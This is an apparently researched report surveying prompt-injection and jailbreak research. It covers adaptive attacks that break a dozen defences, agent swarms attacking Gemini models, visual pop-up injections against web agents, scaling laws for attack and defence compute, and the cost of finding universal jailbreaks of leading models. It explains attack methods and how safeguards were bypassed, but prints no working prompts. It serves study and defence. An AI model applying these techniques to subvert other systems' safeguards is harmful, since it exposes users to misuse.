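The attacking model's learning curve against one defence, Data Sentinel, resembles the one in Go. At first the defence stopped everything the model tried. Partway through training, the model found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly improved them into a reliable attack.

### What happened to the 12 defences

The 12 defences in this experiment relied on four ideas. Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds protective wording optimised by an algorithm. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while their evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Their reinforcement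 learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO.

Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Attacks found with reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, and evolutionary search raised the rate to 96%.

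Four more are the detectors from the start of this report, and PIGuard held up best among them. The other two, MELON and Data Sentinel, depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The attack on Data Sentinel made the system perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The results also depended on the model behind the defence. The table gives the success rates of a fixed attack and of the evolutionary search across 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

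| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

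With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, even with no defence. A developer who tested Spotlighting with the fixed attack would have seen a perfect score and might have credited the defence. The search showed that the undefended model was vulnerable, and that Spotlighting helped somewhat but PromptGuard didn't. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either kind of attack.

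### Five hundred human attackers

The human competition had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, and together they beat every challenge, though most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, for example, at most about 2% of submissions succeeded in any of the six model settings.

The search and the humans attempted 29 of the same scenarios. As a group, the humans succeeded on all 29, but a scenario counted as a success if any one person succeeded. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So most of the humans' lead came from having many people. The comparison is rough because people put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the search had only one run at each.

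Simple programs had always been better than people at attacking image classifiers, but in 2025 people were still finding attacks on language models that programs missed.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

By late 2026, the leading models had become much harder to attack with methods from the year before. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks people found in a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team wanted to know whether this low success rate meant the problem was solved.

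The attacker consisted of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, it had up to 320 queries to make the victim take one specific action unrelated to the user's request. The table shows how many scenarios it broke.

| Model running the attack | Queries | Victim: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Victim: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24 | 0 |
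| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90 | 34 |

A tester using any of the three weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. All three were adaptive, so an adaptive test with too weak an attacker can mislead in the same way as a fixed one.

Two further experiments show what made the search effective. When the Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker could read Argon's private reasoning, it broke 8 scenarios instead of none. When the Argon attacker could save successful methods and reuse them in later scenarios, it broke 95 of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries, up from 66 with a fixed list of methods. The attacker in the table had the fixed list, so its results probably understate what a persistent attacker could do.

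The actions were mostly harmless, which removes one sign of an attack that a model could detect. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test whether the model ignores planted instructions in general, rather than whether it recognises dangerous ones. They also switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller test with those protections on, an attacker based on the open model GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using at most 25 queries on each. These results therefore do not estimate how often a real attack on a Google product would work.

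### Web agents and false pop-ups

AI agents that browse the web face a similar problem with images. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed false pop-ups on copies of ten websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, and the harmful link behind the button didn't appear in the screenshot. An adaptive attacker with ten rounds to adjust the wording and appearance to each defence succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

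Adapting the attack made it much more successful against one defence, SnapGuard, which examines the screenshot for signs of an attack. The success rate rose from 16% to 81% for agents that also read the page's code, and from 24% to 78% for agents that see only the screenshot. But most of the other defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, which succeeded at least 87% of the time. Several of these defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in an older benchmark, where the pop-ups stated their harmful purpose openly, so a more realistic attack was enough to defeat them without any adaptation.

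Retraining one detector on the new pop-ups cut the attack success rate to zero, but the detector then flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. The zero also seems to have been measured on the fixed pop-ups rather than under a new adaptive attack, since the original detector's comparison figures match its results on the fixed ones.

Adaptive attacks don't always raise success rates so dramatically. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a set of defences on a small open model, and the average attack success rate rose from 22% with fixed attacks to 42% with adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. The defences that looked best against fixed attacks still did badly against adaptive ones, which succeeded up to 50% of the time.

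### Which defences held?

The clearest successes in 2026 came from ordinary code that limits what an AI system can do or reveal, whatever the model has been persuaded to try. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to try to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The surrounding program also had a filter that checked each reply before the user saw it, and no secrets got past it in 15,000 attacks. This approach probably works best for secrets that a developer can list in advance. Writing such a filter for harmful advice in general would be much harder.

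Progent checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules about what the agent may do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But this was one hand-written attack on a small model, with no automated search to improve it. Narisetty and colleagues call the result a single small data point.

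Some defences that do rely on a model partly withstood stronger attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which a language model rewrites everything an agent receives from its tools, leaving out any planted instructions. The defence cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to zero. A stronger sequence of attacks, ending with ten rounds of adaptation, succeeded 30% of the time against it and 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor, a rival defence that detects suspicious passages and removes them.

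A jailbreak detector called MTK also did fairly well in its developers' own tests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that MTK still caught 85% of jailbreaks tuned to evade it, while an older detector's catch rate fell to nearly zero. MTK follows how the model's internal representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer, which may be harder to imitate than the representation at a single layer. But the attack was gradient-based, and an evolutionary search or a group of people might evade MTK more often.

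An attack may also fail only because the search never got started. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tested an adaptive attack that learns from a reward. For most of the models and defences tested, the reward stayed at exactly zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* does not count this as evidence of robustness, and rightly so, because the Data Sentinel attack might also have received zero reward under a cruder score.

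### Did the attackers need an unrealistic budget?

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation an attacker needs to break it. A defender could fairly object that real attackers have limits.

Most of these attacks took few queries. When the evolutionary search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. The medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they make the attacks look somewhat easier than they were. The attacks on detectors also used the detector's confidence score, which a real service could keep private.

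A service might notice a hundred suspicious attempts from one account, but an attacker who plants instructions on a web page can practise on a different agent first. Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that had worked on one web agent and tried them unchanged on two others. The pop-ups succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average, so the victim's defenders might see only a single attempt. All three agents used fairly small open models, and attacks may transfer less well to leading models.

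The objection is stronger for the best current models. An attacker needed a model as capable as Gemini 4 Argon to succeed against it, and even then failed in two-thirds of the scenarios after 320 queries.

### Were the defences chosen because they were weak?

Nasr and colleagues chose defences that use a wide range of techniques and attacked each one with the method that seemed most likely to beat it. They left out "plan-then-execute" defences, such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text. The attacks were certain to fail against these in most of the study's scenarios, because planted text can't change an existing plan. The attacks broke all 12 of the defences tested, but because of this selection, that result doesn't estimate the success rate against all defences.

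It may be a reasonable guide to defences that depend on a model noticing or resisting malicious text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues tested eight other published defences against prompt injection and broke each one more than half the time.

Selection also matters less for the narrower claim that fixed attacks are a poor test. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and defence against which the fixed attack never succeeded, counting GPT-5 Mini with no defence as one. The evolutionary search succeeded against them between 47% and 89% of the time, and the fixed test results could not be used to predict which combinations would resist the search better.

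Plan-then-execute defences suit only tasks where the agent can plan before reading the untrusted material, so they can't help an agent whose job is to follow instructions in an email. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and its developers found ways that information could still leak. Narisetty and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this whole family of defences with a standard set of independent adaptive tests. The 12 broken defences were in roughly the same position before October 2025.

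## How does attack success grow with computing power, and can defence keep pace?

A tester who measures attack success at one budget learns little about what ten times that budget would achieve. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied the computing power of both attacker and defender, on language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. (Parameters are a network's weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

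### How to draw an attack-compute curve

Howe and colleagues mostly attacked classifiers, language models trained to choose between two answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. They measured attack success as the share of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. For each curve, they kept the model, task and attack method fixed and ran the attack for more and more steps.

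The study's main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (short pieces of text) to the input and uses the gradient to improve them at each step. The study also used two attacks that don't need the target model's weights. RandomToken tries random additions, and BEAST builds an addition token by token.

Attack compute is the number of arithmetic operations an attack takes. Running a model with $N$ parameters over $D$ tokens takes about $2ND$ operations, and calculating the gradient takes about $4ND$ more. Each attack step therefore takes more compute against a larger model, even if that model is just as easy to fool. To remove this effect, Howe and colleagues divide attack compute by the compute used for pretraining, a model's initial training on a large body of text. The models in Pythia, one of their two model families, were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is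 also proportional to their size. A given number of attack steps is therefore the same fraction of pretraining compute for every Pythia model.

Attack budgets range over several powers of ten, so the horizontal axis is logarithmic, with equal distances for equal multiples. The vertical axis shows the logarithm of the odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. A straight line on these axes means that

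$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $\rho$ is the success rate, $\kappa$ is attack compute, $a$ is the slope of the line and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $a$ is 0.5, so that a hundred times as much compute multiplies the odds by ten. An attack that starts with a 1% success rate reaches 9% with 100 times the compute, 50% with 10,000 times and 91% with a million times. Plotted on ordinary axes, the same attack would seem to do almost nothing and then suddenly succeed.

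Howe and colleagues found that success grew smoothly with compute for every attack and model size, whether or not the victim had any defence.

### Were larger models harder to attack?

Without safety training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. Results for the newer Qwen2.5 family were also mixed.

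The exception was a test that put harmful questions to versions of Qwen2.5 that could give open-ended answers. In this test, the larger models were consistently better at resisting attacks. Howe and colleagues think this is because these versions had already had safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example.

The team then added adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

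By one measure, the defence took little compute. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of pretraining compute on each email succeeded half the time against undefended models. Adversarial training cut this to under 10% and used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute in total, about as much as attacking ten emails.

### Ten doublings against seven

As adversarial training continues, the attacker needs more compute to achieve the same success rate. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute the GCG attack needed for a 2% success rate at each stage of training, and plotted it on logarithmic axes against the compute the defender had used so far. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker must double their compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could maintain the same success rate with less than double the compute.

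Take a slope of 0.7 as an example. If $A$ is attack compute and $D$ is defence compute, then

$$A = kD^{0.7}$$

for some constant $k$. Each doubling by the defender forces the attacker to spend $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6, times as much. After ten doublings, the defender is spending 1,024 times as much as at the start. The attacker needs only seven doublings to match this, or 128 times as much. If both sides had increased their compute 1,024-fold, the attacker would have eight times as much as a 2% success rate requires.

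This comparison covers only growth, and the defender may still need less computing power in total. The defender runs adversarial training once, while the attacker in these experiments had to run a new attack for every input. A spammer who needs to get a million different emails past a filter could therefore need far more computing power than the filter's owner. But an attacker who finds text that works when added to many emails can reuse it without repeating the search. Howe and colleagues tuned each attack to a single input, so their curves don't show how much computing power an attacker would save through reuse.

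### Why larger models might favour the defender

For any one model size, the attacker gains on the defender as both sides use more compute. But developers can also build larger models, and Howe and colleagues found that these took more compute to attack for the same defence compute. If this trend continues, they argue, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

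Even with a slope below 1, the attacker's costs can grow faster than the developer's spending on defence. Suppose the slope is 0.7, and a model ten times as large costs five times as much to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. A developer who makes the model ten times larger and also does ten times as much adversarial training will raise the attacker's cost about 25-fold, roughly fivefold from each change.

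Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, provides some support for this from the team's public data, with an analysis plan registered before looking at the results. Canale measured how much adversarial training it took to cut GCG's success on spam to 10% or less, and found that this compute grew as

$$N^{0.60},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much defence compute, while its pretraining took ten times as much. The defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

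The attack in this analysis always had 128 steps, and the compute needed for each step is proportional to the size of the model. Attacking a model ten times larger therefore took about ten times as much compute, while the defender needed only four times as much to keep the attack's success rate the same.

However, the exponent is based on little data, with only two training runs for each of eight model sizes, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. Its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.78. The training method also changed with size. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attacks used in training grew stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the computing power needed to attack the small models, which would make the exponent look too low. The four smallest models did share one method, but their exponent could be anywhere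 from −0.37 to 0.87. Three other tasks gave estimates between 0.35 and 0.49, though one was too uncertain to classify.

The exponent also applies only if the defender trains against the right attack. No model of any size that had trained only against RandomToken held GCG's success rate to 10%, and the rate never fell below 15%.

Howe and colleagues found a similar limit when they moved the attack text. The models had been trained against text added at the end of the input. When the attacker put it 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their resistance, but some small ones lost much of theirs. When the text was at the beginning, training gave no model reliable protection, so the gains from using more compute for the same training didn't apply to this attack.

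### The price of different attacks

A larger model may deter one kind of attacker but not another. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute, in trillions of operations, needed for harmful requests to reach a 50% success rate against three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model. They compared GCG with stock templates and with PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Size of victim | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
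|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Increase from smallest to largest | 20-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.8-fold |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model protects it well against gradient attacks, which take a lot of compute, but leaves it nearly as exposed to attacks that take little. Within ten steps, the gradient attack GCG succeeded 99% of the time against the smallest model and 73% against the largest, while the success rate of low-compute template attacks fell only from 99% to 94%.

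The 20-fold increase in compute overstates how much harder the larger model was to attack. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so it takes about 15 times as much compute to run, and GCG runs it over a hundred times per step. Only the remaining factor of about 1.3 suggests that the attack needed more steps. The totals also include the compute for a judge model, which checks each answer and is the same size whichever model is attacked. This may be why the compute for template attacks rose so much less than the compute for running the target model.

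An attacker will usually choose the cheapest method that works, so a defender gains little by raising the price of GCG alone. (Arithmetic operations also leave out money and expert time, which may matter more to a human attacker.)

Safety training can protect a model against one attack method while making it more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The training cut PAIR's success rate within ten steps from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. They suggest that the model had learned to resist attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strange strings that the training never covered.

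### Letting the victim reason for longer

A defender can also use more compute at the moment of attack. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers can let them reason for longer, much as KataGo can search more positions before each move. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training.

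In the simplest experiments, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Longer text, more attempts and more steps of gradient search each raised the attacker's success rate. But for a given attack, success usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the attacker planted instructions in a web page. A little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, because a model that hardly reasons may fail to carry out even the attacker's instructions.

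Longer reasoning did not clearly help against requests for harmful information. An attack program that could rephrase each request succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what counts as harmful, which a model can't resolve by reasoning if the rules leave it open. The program often removed any sign of bad intent, so the answer might be allowed under OpenAI's policies even though the automated grader counted it as a failure.

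Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the attackers' work, which is useful but a much smaller effect than in the maths experiments. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks.

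Attackers can target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a way to make o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though this worked less well on o1-preview. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops. A defender could monitor for unusually short or long reasoning. Longer reasoning also uses extra compute on every query, including harmless ones, whereas adversarial training uses it only once. Zaremba and colleagues suggest saving the highest levels of reasoning for high-stakes uses.

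Later tests on other models partly confirmed these results. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest, and it also became better at keeping a secret. As in the OpenAI experiments, longer reasoning made little difference to how models handled harmful requests. But these attacks came from fixed public collections, and nobody adapted them to the longer reasoning.

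The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for failures in the reasoning instead of the final answer. One 14-billion-parameter model avoided the planted instructions in its reasoning about 90% of the time when the reasoning was short, but less than 20% of the time when it was long. If each token has some small chance of revealing what the attacker wants, a longer text is more likely to reveal it, just as repeated tries make a rare failure likely. This matters most when the attacker can read the reasoning and wants a secret, and less when the attacker wants an agent to act, because the agent may consider a planted instruction and still reject it.

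Longer reasoning also helps little when a model has misread its input. In the OpenAI experiments, images altered to fool a different model also fooled a version of o1 that could process images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the o1 model's error rate fell only from 46% to 39% as reasoning increased. They propose that extra compute helps more when training has already prepared the model for the kind of data it sees under attack.

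Researchers used gradient attacks on three similar image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker altered an image containing a written insult to make the model repeat the insult. Telling the model to ignore any text in the image made the attack much harder against the most robust model, but didn't help the least robust one. In another experiment, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. KataGo's search had a similar limit because it relied on a network that misjudged cyclic groups.

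### When the attacker is less capable than the victim

Most of these experiments held the attacker's skill fixed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attacking models' safeguards so that the models would cooperate. Each attacker used methods modelled on human red-teaming and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

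The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They defined the capability gap $\delta$ as the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the victim's. The typical relationship was

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} \approx 1.73\,\delta - 0.79,$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. This gives an S-shaped curve, and a few examples show how steep it is.

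| Attacker's exam score | Victim's exam score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 70% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

A curve fitted to the results of attacks on Qwen2.5 models also closely matched the results for leading Google and OpenAI reasoning models, which were left out of the fit. These reasoning models were all more capable than any of the attackers.

Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training was the cause, as it also led the Llama 2 models to refuse some harmless requests. Newer models tend to be both more capable and better safeguarded, so some of the resistance that the curve shows as an effect of capability may come from safety training.

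A year later, the Gemini experiments by Kurakin and colleagues suggest the same for prompt injection, since only the attacker based on Gemini 4 Argon had any success against Argon. But that attacker did much better with more queries, so the capability gap predicts success only for a given number of queries.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. They represent a human as an attacker who scores 89.8% on the exam, but an exam score is a crude measure of skill at finding flaws. People also learn from one attack to the next, as the team acknowledges, but its simulated attackers didn't.

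General ability predicts an attacker's success even less reliably when the attacker trains against one victim, as the Go adversary showed. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specialised training could make a weak language model a much stronger attacker than their curve predicts, but note that such attackers have often transferred poorly to newer models.

### What a smooth curve can predict

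If an attack's success rises smoothly between 10 steps and 1,000, a tester can estimate the result at 100 with some confidence. Predicting the result at 2,000 steps is also reasonable if the model and the attack stay the same, but predicting it at a million is much riskier. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tuned attack strings on a small model and tested them on a larger one, success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off despite more compute.

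By contrast, the Go adversary's early progress understated how successful it would become. Its win rate against KataGo with deep search stayed near zero for a long time and then rose steeply. Attack success may grow more smoothly when the attacker keeps improving one kind of trick, as GCG does, than when it has to discover a new one.

Defenders can't predict how well one attack method will work from the curve for another. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, changing the attack method shifted the whole curve, and the best method worked across larger capability gaps. Similarly, a defender who had measured only RandomToken could not have predicted GCG's results from RandomToken's curve.

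New methods can help the defender too. GCG uses a lot of compute to generate examples for adversarial training, and Howe and colleagues point out that methods needing less compute already exist and might change the slope in the defender's favour. Their slope therefore describes one attack and one defence, on models far smaller than today's leading systems.

An attack curve is most useful as an upper limit on the compute an attacker needs. If GCG reaches a 50% success rate with a certain amount of compute, an attacker with access to the weights needs at most that much to reach the same rate, and a better method would need less.

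## How much effort does it take to break the safeguards of leading AI models?

Attackers of leading commercial models usually can't see the weights, so they can't use gradient attacks directly. They send text to a company's service and read the replies. This mainly takes working time and usage fees, so recent tests of these models report effort in hours and dollars.

In most of the tests, testers look for universal jailbreaks. Someone planning a cyberattack or trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, and a universal jailbreak would let them get those answers without having to find a new, narrow jailbreak for each one.

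### What layers of safeguards changed

Refusal training gives a model one line of defence, which an attacker gets past by finding a wording that makes the model comply. In 2025 some companies began to add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI added several layers of defence to ChatGPT Agent in July. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) credits the strongest safeguards of 2026 to more than a year of work on such systems.

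When a model has both an input and an output classifier, an attacker needs a prompt that passes the input classifier, gets the model to comply, and produces an answer that passes the output classifier. If each of these three layers stops 95% of attacks and they fail independently, 1 attack in 8,000 gets through, but as many as 1 in 20 might if the layers tend to miss the same attacks. Layers therefore help most when their weaknesses differ. They help less if the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt, because the attacker can then work on one layer at a time.

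Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows what the layers cost ordinary users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they catch some harmless requests too, and on average they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. (Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, for approved organisations.)

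### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with AI companies to test their safeguards. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort required varied widely, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). For one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked on 98% of requests about biological misuse. For a system released six months later, an expert needed over seven hours and had to develop a new attack, which worked on 89%.

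That is about a 40-fold increase. Seven hours is still less than a working day for a specialist, though UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer. The institute doesn't name the two systems, so part of the increase may reflect a difference between companies rather than six months of progress. Its other comparisons make this explanation quite plausible.

| What differed | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
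|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Company, for two recent models | 30 minutes | over ten times as long |
| Subject of the requests, for one model | 10 minutes (not biology) | 5 hours (biology) |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

The same model took 30 times as long to break for biological misuse as for another kind of misuse. The gap must come mostly from the requests themselves and the safeguards aimed at them, because the model's general ability was the same in both cases. UK AISI points out that some classifiers cover only one category of request, and that companies can more easily block categories with few legitimate uses.

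UK AISI also compared models' scores on a science exam with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Panfilov and colleagues had found that more capable models resisted automated attackers better, but suspected that safety training partly explained this. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

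### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI is a research nonprofit whose staff include Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who both worked on the Go attacks. In July 2026 its team ran the same attacks against four leading models: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5. (Gemini's tests began in the last days of June.)

Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of which they adapted from public sources. These can be combined in over 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. They then tried to get help with 360 harmful requests, split evenly between five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

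Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
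|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries | 15 of 360 | 1 of 360 | 1 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the expert | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are averages over all the jailbreaks that the random search found. Many of these were near-copies of each other, and an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a first universal jailbreak in a given domain. The estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, except in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

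The estimated price of a jailbreak depends a lot on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok, while the estimate for a first jailbreak is $206. The estimates also assume that the attacker drops weak candidates after a few requests. An attacker who tested every candidate thoroughly would pay about $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini instead of $581. None of these changes in method altered the order of the models. But all the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a newcomer would spend.

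Filters separate from the model probably explain some of the pattern. When the team sent the requests without any jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of the cyberattack requests. Grok's service blocked over 80% of the biology requests and none of the cyberattack requests. For both models, biology was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak. Fable 5's service blocked every request in every domain. Other safeguards can work too. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked less than 3% of plain chemistry requests, yet nobody on the team found a universal jailbreak in that domain.

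A new version doesn't always have better safeguards. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, and none of them worked universally in that domain against Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Random search against an expert

The expert found 6 times as many universal jailbreaks as random search against Grok, and 13 times as many against Gemini, in half as many attempts. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

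The expert worked without feedback from the models under test, relying on experience of what tends to work. The expert reused a few effective building blocks and left out those that do nothing or get in the way. The team also made the expert spread the attempts evenly over 23 basic strategies and didn't let the set favour any one model. An expert who concentrated on Gemini's weak points would probably have done even better.

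The expert succeeded mostly where random search had already succeeded. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the rank correlation between the two kinds of search was 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks on the same weak points more effective but doesn't uncover new ones. That is reasonable for this experiment, but the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks as the random search. An expert free to invent new ones, as UK AISI's expert had to for its seven-hour jailbreak, might have found weaknesses that random search couldn't reach.

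### What does finding nothing for $14,200 show?

If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. That is a useful result, since the share was 6.3% for Grok. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the untested ones could still include a very large number of universal jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker who follows their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The figure is the same for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It seems to measure how far the team searched, and it can't be used to tell which of the two stronger models is harder to break. The true cost could be $15,000 or $1.5 million, or a universal jailbreak may not exist.

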